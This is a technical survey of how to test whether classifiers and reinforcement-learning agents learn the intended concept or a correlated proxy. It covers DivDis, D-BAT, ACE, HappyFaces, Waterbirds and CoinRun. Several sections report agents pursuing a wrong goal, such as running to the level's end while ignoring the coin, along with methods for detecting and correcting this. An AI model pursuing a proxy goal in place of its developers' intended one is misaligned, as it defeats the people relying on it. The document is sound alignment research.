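Suppose Detector A flags 95 percent of conflict cases and 90 percent of harmless novelties, while Detector B flags 85 percent and 5 percent. If neither flags familiar pictures, A would score higher on a test without harmless novelties. But suppose the detectors receive 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, of which only 10 are conflict cases. A raises about 900 alarms, and B raises about 58. B is much more useful, but only about 15 percent of its alarms are real. A test with equal numbers of conflict cases and harmless novelties would overstate that share, so the tester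 should also calculate it using the frequency of conflict cases expected in use.

### Pictures that people disagree about

For an ambiguous picture, such as one of a faint smirk, the tester can use cross-entropy to compare the system's probabilities with the spread of human labels. But cross-entropy mixes the system's error with the picture's ambiguity, because even a prediction that exactly matches the spread of labels gets a poor score when people disagree.

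Suppose nine people look at a smirk and six call it happy. A system gives "happy" a probability of 0.9. Its cross-entropy is

−[⅔ ln 0.9 + ⅓ ln 0.1] = 0.84.

A system that answered exactly two thirds would score 0.64, the lowest possible score. The first system's avoidable error is therefore 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20. Statisticians call this difference the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Now suppose all nine people call a broad smile happy, and the system gives "happy" a probability of 0.7. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and the lowest possible score is 0, so all 0.36 is avoidable. Raw cross-entropy makes the smirk look like the bigger failure, even though the system did worse on the broad smile.

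Nine labels are too few to judge one picture, since the margin of error on six out of nine is about 31 percentage points. Averaging over many pictures helps, and so does asking raters for more than yes or no. In *Multi-dimensional, nuanced and subjective*, nine people rated how strongly each face showed each of six emotions. One face was simply happy, while another was both happy and surprised. The researchers kept the whole spread of ratings for each emotion, so a system could get credit for predicting a mixture.

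Many datasets include only average ratings. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. One collection of 2,052 photographs did not include individual ratings, so the researchers could not compare the models with the agreement between raters. Instead, they scored the models against the expression each photographed person had posed.

Their results also show that the way a tester extracts an answer affects the score. They first asked 11 models to name one of six expressions. They then asked a yes-or-no question about each expression and took the one with the highest probability of "yes" as the answer. The second method raised average accuracy by 3 percentage points, but lowered one model's accuracy by 6.3 points and another's by 2. The average gain is small, and a tester who tried both methods and kept the better one for each model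 would inflate the scores.

### Repeated training runs

Training usually starts from random numbers, so running the same program twice on the same data can produce two different classifiers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) found that equally accurate models can behave differently out of distribution. The score from one run may therefore be a poor guide to the score from the next.

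Later work found that separate runs can also share a mistake. *Diversify and Disambiguate* explains that simplicity bias persists in an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, because each network still favors simple rules. This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings. If one feature is much easier to learn than the others, almost every run will probably use it, but if two are about equally easy, which one a run uses may depend on its random start. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that they learned the intended concept.

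When runs differ, their average can be misleading. If five runs get 2, 3, 4, 95 and 96 percent of the conflict cases right, the average is 40 percent, even though three learned the wrong concept and two learned the right one. The tester should report every run, or at least how many followed each concept.

A few runs cannot rule out a common failure. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* used two runs per setting in its CelebA experiment, which may be enough to spot a large trend. But if two runs out of two learn the intended concept, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ten successes out of ten lower this upper limit to 26 percent, and getting it below 5 percent takes 59 out of 59. Running 59 is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large model that costs millions of dollars to train.

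### Looking for the rule behind the answers

A correct answer on a matched picture does not show which rule the system used. To find out, the tester can look for other pictures that expose the rule, or examine the network's internal signals.

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, automated the search for revealing pictures. The user chooses a range of realistic pictures and a level of confidence, such as near certainty that a scene contains a sphere. The program then looks for pictures *x* for which the classifier's output *f*(*x*) matches the chosen confidence *c*. By Bayes' rule,

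P(*x* | *f*(*x*) = *c*) ∝ P(*x*) · P(*f*(*x*) = *c* | *x*).

The first factor on the right favors realistic pictures, and the second favors those that produce the chosen confidence. Exact matches are too rare to find by random search, so the program also accepts near matches. It repeatedly changes the picture at random and tends to keep changes that improve the fit.

To find mistakes, the user excludes a type of object from the possible pictures and asks for scenes in which the classifier is confident that the object is present. Booth and colleagues did this with CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. One resulting scene contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1 percent confident that it contained one sphere. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to the answer, pointed to a small red cylinder. When the researchers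 removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1 percent. This was better evidence than the map because it showed directly that the answer depended on the cylinder.

Ordinary test sets contain few examples that a classifier gets confidently wrong. Booth and colleagues found 84 confident errors among 10,000 handwritten digits, but 60 of them were due to wrong labels in the dataset. They also tested a classifier on kinds of clothing missing from its training data. By searching for confident errors, they found bags that the classifier mistook for ankle boots, an error it had not made on the test set.

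Booth and colleagues also compared two digit classifiers, one of which had adapted to the new style of digit using unlabeled examples. The adapted classifier was more accurate overall (71 percent versus 61 percent), but less accurate when each was tested on generated digits it was confident about (72 percent versus 80 percent). They took this as a sign of overconfidence. They may be right, but they labeled only about 100 digits for each classifier, so the eight-point difference could be due to chance.

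When a search for pictures that leave a classifier undecided finds nothing, either such pictures are rare or the search is too weak. Booth and colleagues tested which explanation held in one case. They searched for realistic generated digits that a classifier scored as equally likely to be either of two numbers, and rarely found any. They then deliberately trained another classifier to be undecided and ran the same search, which succeeded for all ten pairs of numbers they tried. The original classifier was therefore almost never undecided about realistic digits. Testers should run a check like this before concluding from an empty search that such pictures are rare.

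The method also works only when a fairly short list of numbers can describe each picture, and the networks that generate pictures may leave out some kinds of picture entirely. Booth and colleagues had no estimate of how much of the relevant range they had covered, and they warn that finding no bad examples does not mean there are none. For example, a tester could search for unsmiling faces that the face classifier confidently labels happy. But if the generator had learned only from the labeled pictures, it might never print HAPPY on an unsmiling face, and the search would miss the conflict.

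An internal probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature, such as a smile, from a network's internal signals. If the probe succeeds, the network represents smiles, but its answers may still depend on the word.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* suggests checking which region of a picture each classifier relies on, which requires no labels for the conflict cases. This could work for HappyFaces, where the word and the smile are in different places. It would not work for Geirhos and colleagues' cat with elephant skin, because the shape and the texture cover the same pixels. The tester instead has to change only the texture and see whether the answer changes.

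## Methods that produce several candidate concepts and ask which was meant

To score above the 0.75 floor on HappyFaces, a program has to learn a second rule that fits the same labels. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, because the first rule already makes no errors. Several methods encourage it by penalizing classifiers that give the same answers on unlabeled pictures. A person then chooses which classifier to keep.

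### How DivDis works

Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University introduced one such method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses a single network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head makes its own prediction, but the heads share the rest of the network, so adding one requires little extra computation.

Training minimizes a sum of three terms,

Σᵢ Fit(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*fᵢ*; *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σᵢ Balance(*fᵢ*),

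where *fᵢ* is the *i*th head and the two λs are weights that the developer chooses. The first term is each head's error on the labeled pictures, so every head has to fit the labels.

The second term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled pictures. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of pictures on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*, then

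*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

The penalty is zero if the two heads' answers are statistically independent. It is high if the heads always agree, and just as high if they always give opposite answers, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's. The penalty therefore discourages a head that simply reverses another.

The third term compares how often a head gives each answer on the unlabeled pictures with the proportions the developer expects. Without it, a head could fit the labeled pictures and classify every unlabeled one as happy. The second term would not penalize this, because a constant answer provides no information about any other head's answers.

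After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads' answers differ. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee, Yao and Finn found that DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 percent on Waterbirds with the labeled exceptions removed. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8 percent, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0 percent. Asking a person to choose between them helped little because neither network had learned to recognize the birds.

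Once its heads differed, DivDis needed far fewer labels. On the same task, DivDis with 4 labels beat two other methods that used 128. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and in the labeled set the digit always matched the vehicle. DivDis classified the vehicles with over 75 percent accuracy, while three standard methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to identify the better head.

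DivDis also did well on a large medical dataset, where the task is to find tumors in tissue images from a hospital absent from the labeled data. It scored 90.4 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for the best of five rival methods that used unlabeled images. This shows that the method can handle large, realistic datasets, but it is less direct evidence about concept extrapolation because the dataset was not built around two known concepts.

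### Why rare conflict cases defeat DivDis

The unlabeled pictures in the Waterbirds experiment came from the validation set, where half of each bird type appears on the wrong background. This suits DivDis very well because the background does not predict the bird type in these pictures. A rule that classifies by bird and one that classifies by background therefore have no mutual information, and DivDis does not penalize the pair.

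At lower mix rates, the correct rules do incur a penalty. Suppose the unlabeled HappyFaces pictures contain equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, and equal numbers of the two words. If the mix rate is *r*, the mutual information between the word and the expression, in bits, is

*I* = 1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*).

Two heads that each call half the pictures happy must disagree on half of them to avoid the penalty entirely. If fewer than half the pictures are conflict cases, the heads must also disagree on some matched pictures, and one head will be wrong on each of those. The table shows the effect for 10,000 unlabeled pictures.

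| Mix rate | Mutual information of the correct rules | Conflict cases | Matched pictures on which one head must be wrong to avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 5,000 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 100 | 4,900 |

At 10 percent, the second term favors a pair of heads that makes 4,000 mistakes over a pair that makes none. The first term discourages those mistakes, because the matched unlabeled pictures look like the labeled ones. Training ends in a compromise that depends on how the terms are weighted. Lowering λ₁ reduces the pressure to make mistakes, but also the pressure to find a second rule.

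The best mix rate depends on the proportions of the classes, so it is not always 50 percent. Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct rules avoid the penalty only when the mix rate equals the rate at which the rules would disagree if they were independent. In their version of CelebA, where blond men are rare, the actual and required rates are both about 75 percent.

### D-BAT and disagreement on every picture

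Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues developed a related method, D-BAT, at about the same time and described it in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains one network in the ordinary way and then a second one that has to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabeled pictures. For each unlabeled picture, the penalty is

−log [*p*₁(happy) *p*₂(sad) + *p*₁(sad) *p*₂(happy)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both give "happy" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network lowers its probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

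Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case where color and shape both predict the label perfectly in the labeled data, the first network uses only color, and the unlabeled data contain only examples where the two features conflict. The second network then minimizes its penalty by using only shape.

D-BAT was also tested on images. In one dataset, the color of each handwritten digit matched the digit during training but was random during testing. An ordinary network scored 12.3 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, and the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2 percent. On the pictures that join a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0 to 73.3 percent.

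The unlabeled pictures did not have to show the same objects as the test. Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabeled cars and trucks with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, and D-BAT still scored 58.0 percent, against 50.0 for ordinary training. In the task that used pictures joining a digit to an item of clothing, a similar replacement lowered accuracy only from 94.8 to 89.0 percent. Unrelated pictures can therefore help a network find a second feature, but they help much less when that feature is harder to find, as with the cars and trucks.

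The objection to DivDis applies even more strongly to D-BAT, which penalizes agreement on every unlabeled picture. At a mix rate of 10 percent, nine out of ten pictures have only one sensible label, and the second network can avoid the penalty on those only by mislabeling them. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the penalty's weight low. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from 1 down to one millionth, with the lowest for the tumor images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a separate study, also found both methods highly sensitive to the makeup of the unlabeled data.

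The second network may also learn to recognize which dataset a picture came from. If the unlabeled faces were slightly darker than the labeled ones, it could read the word on bright pictures and reverse its answer on dark ones. It would then fit the labels and disagree with the first network on every unlabeled picture without learning anything about smiles. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

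A developer can also keep both D-BAT networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. After training on five CIFAR-10 categories, groups of four ordinary networks often gave unfamiliar images a top probability above 0.9. D-BAT groups mostly stayed below 0.7, and their accuracy on familiar images was less than a percentage point lower. Their disagreement helps detect unfamiliar images, but D-BAT would also train its networks to disagree about a smiling face with HAPPY in an unfamiliar typeface, where there is no reason for doubt.

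*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to work without a separate unlabeled set. This makes the method easier to use, but dropping the unlabeled set from HappyFaces would remove the only pictures in which the word and the expression conflict.

### ACE and the HappyFaces record

Aligned AI's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), encourages disagreement on only some of the unlabeled pictures. In the two-head version that Daniels and colleagues describe, the program multiplies the heads' probabilities for each unlabeled picture to estimate how likely the first head is to answer "happy" and the second "sad", and does the same for the reverse. It selects the pictures with the highest values and trains the heads as if those disagreements were correct.

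The developer sets the minimum share of pictures on which the heads should disagree. With 10,000 pictures and a minimum of 10 percent, the program would select 500 pictures for each kind of disagreement. At first, the choices are almost arbitrary because the heads differ only slightly. The program therefore starts the share at zero and raises it gradually. Each round of training strengthens existing disagreements.

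Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of rules incurs no penalty if the minimum is no higher than the true mix rate. They also showed that D-BAT has this property only when every unlabeled picture is a conflict case. They point out that the property is not sufficient, since ordinary training has no disagreement penalty and so has it too.

The proof also applies to the unlabeled set as a whole, whereas the program processes it in small batches. With 64 pictures in a batch and a minimum of 10 percent, the program selects three pictures for each kind of disagreement. If the true mix rate is also 10 percent, about 37 percent of random batches contain fewer than three smiling faces marked SAD, so the program has to train on some wrong answers. Setting the minimum well below the expected mix rate is therefore safer.

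Setting the minimum too low also hurts performance. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets at mix rates from 10 to 100 percent. ACE with a minimum of 10 percent was best at a mix rate of 10 percent but got worse as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50 percent, it was best at rates of 50 percent and above but did poorly below that. A developer therefore needs to know the mix rate to choose between the two versions.

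Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many minimums and choosing the highest one that doesn't sharply increase error on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images but only a moderate one on photographs. They chose the cutoff for a "sharp" increase using the true mix rates and test results, so the cutoff needs testing on new data.

A further test used the original Waterbirds dataset, including its labeled exceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one head matched to the bird and the other to the background.

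| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's clearest advantage is in background accuracy, where its better version beat DivDis by almost 18 points. Its three-point lead in worst-group accuracy is well within the variation between runs. Lee, Yao and Finn had measured a worst-group accuracy of 81.0 percent for DivDis on Waterbirds, more than 13 points above the figure in the table. They tuned it with labeled pictures from the new setting, which Daniels and colleagues did not do, so the choice of tuning data may matter more than the choice between these two methods.

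The HappyFaces results are older and harder to check. In 2022, Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, one tuned for low mix rates. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the company's best results were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent and a normalized area of 0.903 for rates from 0 to 30 percent. The first score is 70 percent of the way from the 0.75 floor to a perfect score, so the method largely separated the two features.

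Aligned AI built both the benchmark and the winning method. It also chose a range of mix rates that excludes 50 percent, where DivDis works best. Low rates are a reasonable choice, since conflicts may be rare in practice, but they made a win over DivDis more likely. The company had not yet published its method, so outsiders could not check the result.

*CoinRun* (2023) applied ACE to a platform game. In September 2025, Daniels and colleagues published the ACE formula for image and text classifiers in enough detail for other researchers to program it, and noted that a patent was pending. HappyFaces was not among their six datasets, so the paper does not confirm the 2022 scores. It is also not an independent test of ACE, because Armstrong and Gorman are among its authors and Aligned AI paid for part of the work.

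### Methods that need labeled conflict cases

Other methods ask people for more information before training. Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA to study one of these, Group DRO. It needs to know which group each training picture belongs to, such as landbirds on water. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all pictures, but Group DRO minimizes the error of the group with the highest error,

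min over networks of [max over groups *g* of (average error in *g*)].

A rule based on the background does badly on this measure because it gets every landbird on water wrong. But if the labeled data contain no landbirds on water, that group is empty and can't affect the result. Lee, Yao and Finn found that when the correlation was perfect, Group DRO, ordinary training and a third method trailed DivDis by up to 35 points in worst-group accuracy. They note that those three methods were not designed for that case and did not use the unlabeled pictures.

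Last-layer retraining takes less computation. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its final layer on a small set of examples, with equal numbers from each group. This can work if the network already represents both the bird and the background, and its only error is giving the background too much weight. DivDis, using 4 labels, beat this method and one other that each used 128.

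When the labeled data do contain conflict cases, DivDis has no clear advantage. Lee, Yao and Finn compared it with Just Train Twice, which trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the pictures the first round got wrong. With group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice had the higher worst-group accuracy, with 86.7 percent to DivDis's 85.6 on Waterbirds and 81.1 to 55.0 on CelebA. Without group labels for tuning, DivDis was ahead on both, with 81.0 percent to 62.5 on Waterbirds and 55.0 to 40.6 on CelebA. A developer who can name the groups and find examples of each should probably use that knowledge directly. DivDis and ACE are more useful when nobody has noticed that two features always occur together.

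People can also supply similarity judgments instead of labels. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a model to people's judgments of which images are alike, then used it to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models matched human judgments better and were more robust on unfamiliar data. Such training could make a smile easier for a network to find. But it would not determine whether a developer who labeled the HappyFaces pictures meant the smile or the word, since people can see both and may consider either more important.

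### What a question to a person buys

One correct yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two classifiers. In general, *q* answers can distinguish between at most 2^*q* classifiers, so choosing among eight requires at least three answers.

Three labels are enough to find the right rule among eight only if each picture divides the remaining candidates evenly. If every picture sets one rule against the other seven, it can take seven labels. The ranking in DivDis favors even splits because it adds up the differences between all pairs of heads. An even split of eight heads produces 16 disagreeing pairs, while a split of one against seven produces 7. But DivDis picks all its pictures at once. If the top 16 all split the heads into the same two groups of four, 16 labels provide no more information than one. With more than two heads, the program should choose each picture after seeing the previous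 answer.

Choosing the pictures at random wastes many questions when conflicts are rare. At a mix rate of 10 percent, 16 random pictures have a 19 percent chance of including no conflict case, and at 1 percent the chance is 85 percent. At either rate, a program that asks about the pictures on which its heads disagree most could get a useful answer to its first question, provided the heads had learned the right features.

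People also make mistakes. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, three questions identify the right one of eight candidates only 73 percent of the time. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92 percent, if their mistakes are independent, but requires nine answers. Nine is still far fewer than the number of labels a new classifier would need.

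In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask and colleagues give an example of such a question. They recreated the faulty tank detector by training a version of CLIP on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on unlabeled pictures in which brightness was a less reliable sign of a tank.

Aligned AI's software then produced a second classifier and picked out the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. The first classifier labelled one picture a tank and the other a forest, and the second did the reverse. Leask and colleagues say these two pictures are enough for a person to see that the second classifier is right and that the first had been relying on brightness.

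A person can easily answer this question, and the answer also explains the original error. But the demonstration is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because it gives no accuracy figures and covers only one pair of concepts. CLIP may also have already been able to recognize tanks. A reader who asked for technical details was told to wait for a later paper.

### When the intended concept is missing

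A program that asks which candidate is best will always get an answer, even if every candidate is wrong. An experiment by Lee, Yao and Finn shows how easily this can happen. Each picture combined four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four predicted the label perfectly in the labeled data. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each feature and the reported upper bound. Guessing would score 50 percent.

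| Feature | Upper bound | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| House number | 89.7 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| Clothing | 77.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 68.7 | 51.5 | 53.4 |

The weak results in that column are unsurprising, because two heads cannot represent four separate features. Four heads could have represented them, but none learned much about the photographs. If the designer had meant the photograph, asking more questions would not have found a good classifier among the four. A competing method with 16 separate networks did somewhat better on the photographs, at 58.4 percent. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is right, but choosing safely among them takes more labels.

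The answers can also show that neither candidate is the intended concept. Suppose two heads disagree on 16 pictures and a person labels all of them. If the intended concept is unrelated to either head, each should get about eight right, and the chance that one of them gets at least 14 right is about 0.4 percent. A tester could therefore reject both heads unless one reaches 14, instead of accepting whichever is ahead. The tester would then be unlikely to accept an unrelated head, but could still accept one that usually agrees with the intended concept.

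Some wrong pairs of rules also satisfy the training objective. One head could learn "smiling and marked HAPPY" and the other "smiling or marked HAPPY". These rules disagree on every conflict case. DivDis penalizes this pair at a mix rate of 50 percent, because the heads' answers share about 0.12 bits of information and neither head calls half the pictures happy. Daniels and colleagues' usual version of ACE also penalizes it, because the first head never answers "happy" when the second answers "sad". But the version they used for unbalanced datasets such as Waterbirds doesn't require both kinds of disagreement. Its formula gives the "and/or" pair the same perfect score as the correct pair, so it relies on the network's other tendencies to find the correct one.

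A tester could expose the "and/or" pair by asking about both kinds of conflict case. If the intended concept is the expression, the "or" rule is right about smiling faces marked SAD but wrong about unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, so it would get a perfect score on sixteen questions about only the first kind.

Asking only about pictures on which the heads disagree cannot expose a mistake that all the heads share. If both heads misclassify smiling children because the labeled faces were all adults, they will agree about those pictures, and the program will never ask about them. The tester should therefore also label a random sample of pictures on which the heads agree. If the shared mistake affects 3 percent of those pictures, a sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one misclassified picture.

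## Testing agents that learn goals from reward

An agent is a program that acts in a game or other environment. Its actions partly determine what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answers don't affect which picture it sees next. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. Rewards guide an agent's training as labels guide a classifier's, and they can likewise fit more than one goal.

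An agent's own success can take it into unfamiliar situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step games, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had experienced levels without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games. Testing the first agent only on 25-step games would not have revealed the problem.

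A small error rate also adds up over many steps. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step survives 200 steps only 13 percent of the time. A low score may therefore come from occasional mistakes rather than a wrong goal, and the tester has to find out which.

### Failures of skill and failures of goal

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues separate the two by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was trying to reach some goal *R*. The other is that it was following a fixed rule *d*, which links situations to moves without aiming at anything. They call the second kind of system a device. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the possible goals or rules:

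p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | *R*) p(*R*) and p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | *d*) p(*d*).

If the agent earns little reward in the new setting and the first probability is higher on average, the failure is in its goal. If the second is higher, the failure is in its skill.

The researchers tested this method on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. One program always walked to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was only 0.07 for another program, which had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The method worked well here because the researchers could list every possible goal. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

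In more complicated games, researchers usually judge agents by watching them play. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and received repeated penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it had received.

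Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. An agent without this ability may go to the wrong place only because it can't reach the right one. To test for this ability, they suggest checking whether a little extra training produces the intended behavior much faster than training from scratch.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. In every level, an agent therefore earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to go to the right end.

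Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right end of the level. In a talk on the same work, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of skill, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's picture of the game.

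An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end touched it more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test levels. In a similar result from an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level later found coins anywhere in it. Such training levels show which goal the designer meant, as the labeled landbirds on water do in Waterbirds, so a test of concept extrapolation has to leave them out.

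In another game from the same study, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

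Another maze removed position as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it generalized by color. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects one after the other, and then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, so the disagreement between the two studies may simply reflect how the designers drew the objects.

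The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. A preference for the first object often persisted through later training on a second one, and when the two objects shared a color or shape, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. So a tester who knows only the last stage of training may predict the wrong behavior.

It is also easy to misidentify the goal of an agent that has clearly learned the wrong one. The CoinRun agent's goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the estimates from the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them.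 Anyone who had used the critic to work out the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

### ACE on CoinRun

*CoinRun*, the 2023 paper from Aligned AI, applied ACE to this problem. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, which provided examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly to the right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. The agent received no rewards on these levels, so the images served as the unlabeled data.

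ACE used both sets of images to produce two candidate reward functions. One gave high scores for reaching the right end and the other for getting the coin. The "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two rewards. The other version could show a person two images, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and ask which was correct. It then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

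The researchers compared both versions with a standard agent and with a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the right-moving program |
|---|---|---|
| Right-moving program | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
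| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's success rate of 59 percent is weak evidence that it learned to get the coin, because the baseline, a right-moving program that uses no information about coins, does almost as well. The researchers also watched the agents play. In one level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jumped over the coin, but only the ACE agent went back for it.

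With so many levels, chance differences between them could shift each percentage by only about 0.4 points, but differences between training runs could be much larger. The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, which is true if each agent is measured by its margin over the right-moving program. But the ACE agent missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. A tester could find out how many of these misses were due to a lack of skill by training another agent with the true reward in levels with randomly placed coins and using its score as a ceiling.

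The ACE agent had 100,000 steps of practice in the new levels, while the standard agent had none. Practice alone probably does not explain the gain, because 100,000 steps is tiny compared with the standard agent's 200 million training steps. A second control, in which another agent gets the same practice with a reward for going right, would show whether it does.

The human question was unusually easy because a coin is recognizable in a single image, and anyone who has played a platform game knows that players are supposed to collect coins. Choosing between "move right" and "stand next to the wall", two proxies that Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues found in a single agent, would be much harder. Two images of the character beside the wall could both score highly, and the person would not know what they were choosing between. Short videos that include the character's next few moves would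 work better. The example also made it possible to pursue both goals, because an agent that goes to the right end can still get the coin, whereas directly opposed goals would conflict.

### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

A developer may be able to teach an agent the right goal with ordinary rewards by choosing the training levels more carefully. Standard training maximizes average reward, so it does little to correct mistakes that rarely affect reward. Suppose a mouse can earn at most 1 point per level and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1 percent of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it can end with the mouse still running to the corner every time.

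Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of this result. They then studied a different objective, based on regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible result in a level:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward.

In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce the highest regret the adversary can find. For the mouse that always runs to the corner, the adversary would choose levels with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse can lose almost the full point in each one, so it must learn to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if this training gets within a small margin of its optimum, the agent's average reward under any mix of the available levels is within the same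 margin of the best possible.

The proof assumes an ideal adversary, so the researchers also tested real training methods in three grid worlds, varying the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from a proxy. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10 percent in two worlds and 1 percent in the third. In the maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method produced agents that learned the true goal when the share was 1 percent. The best method succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

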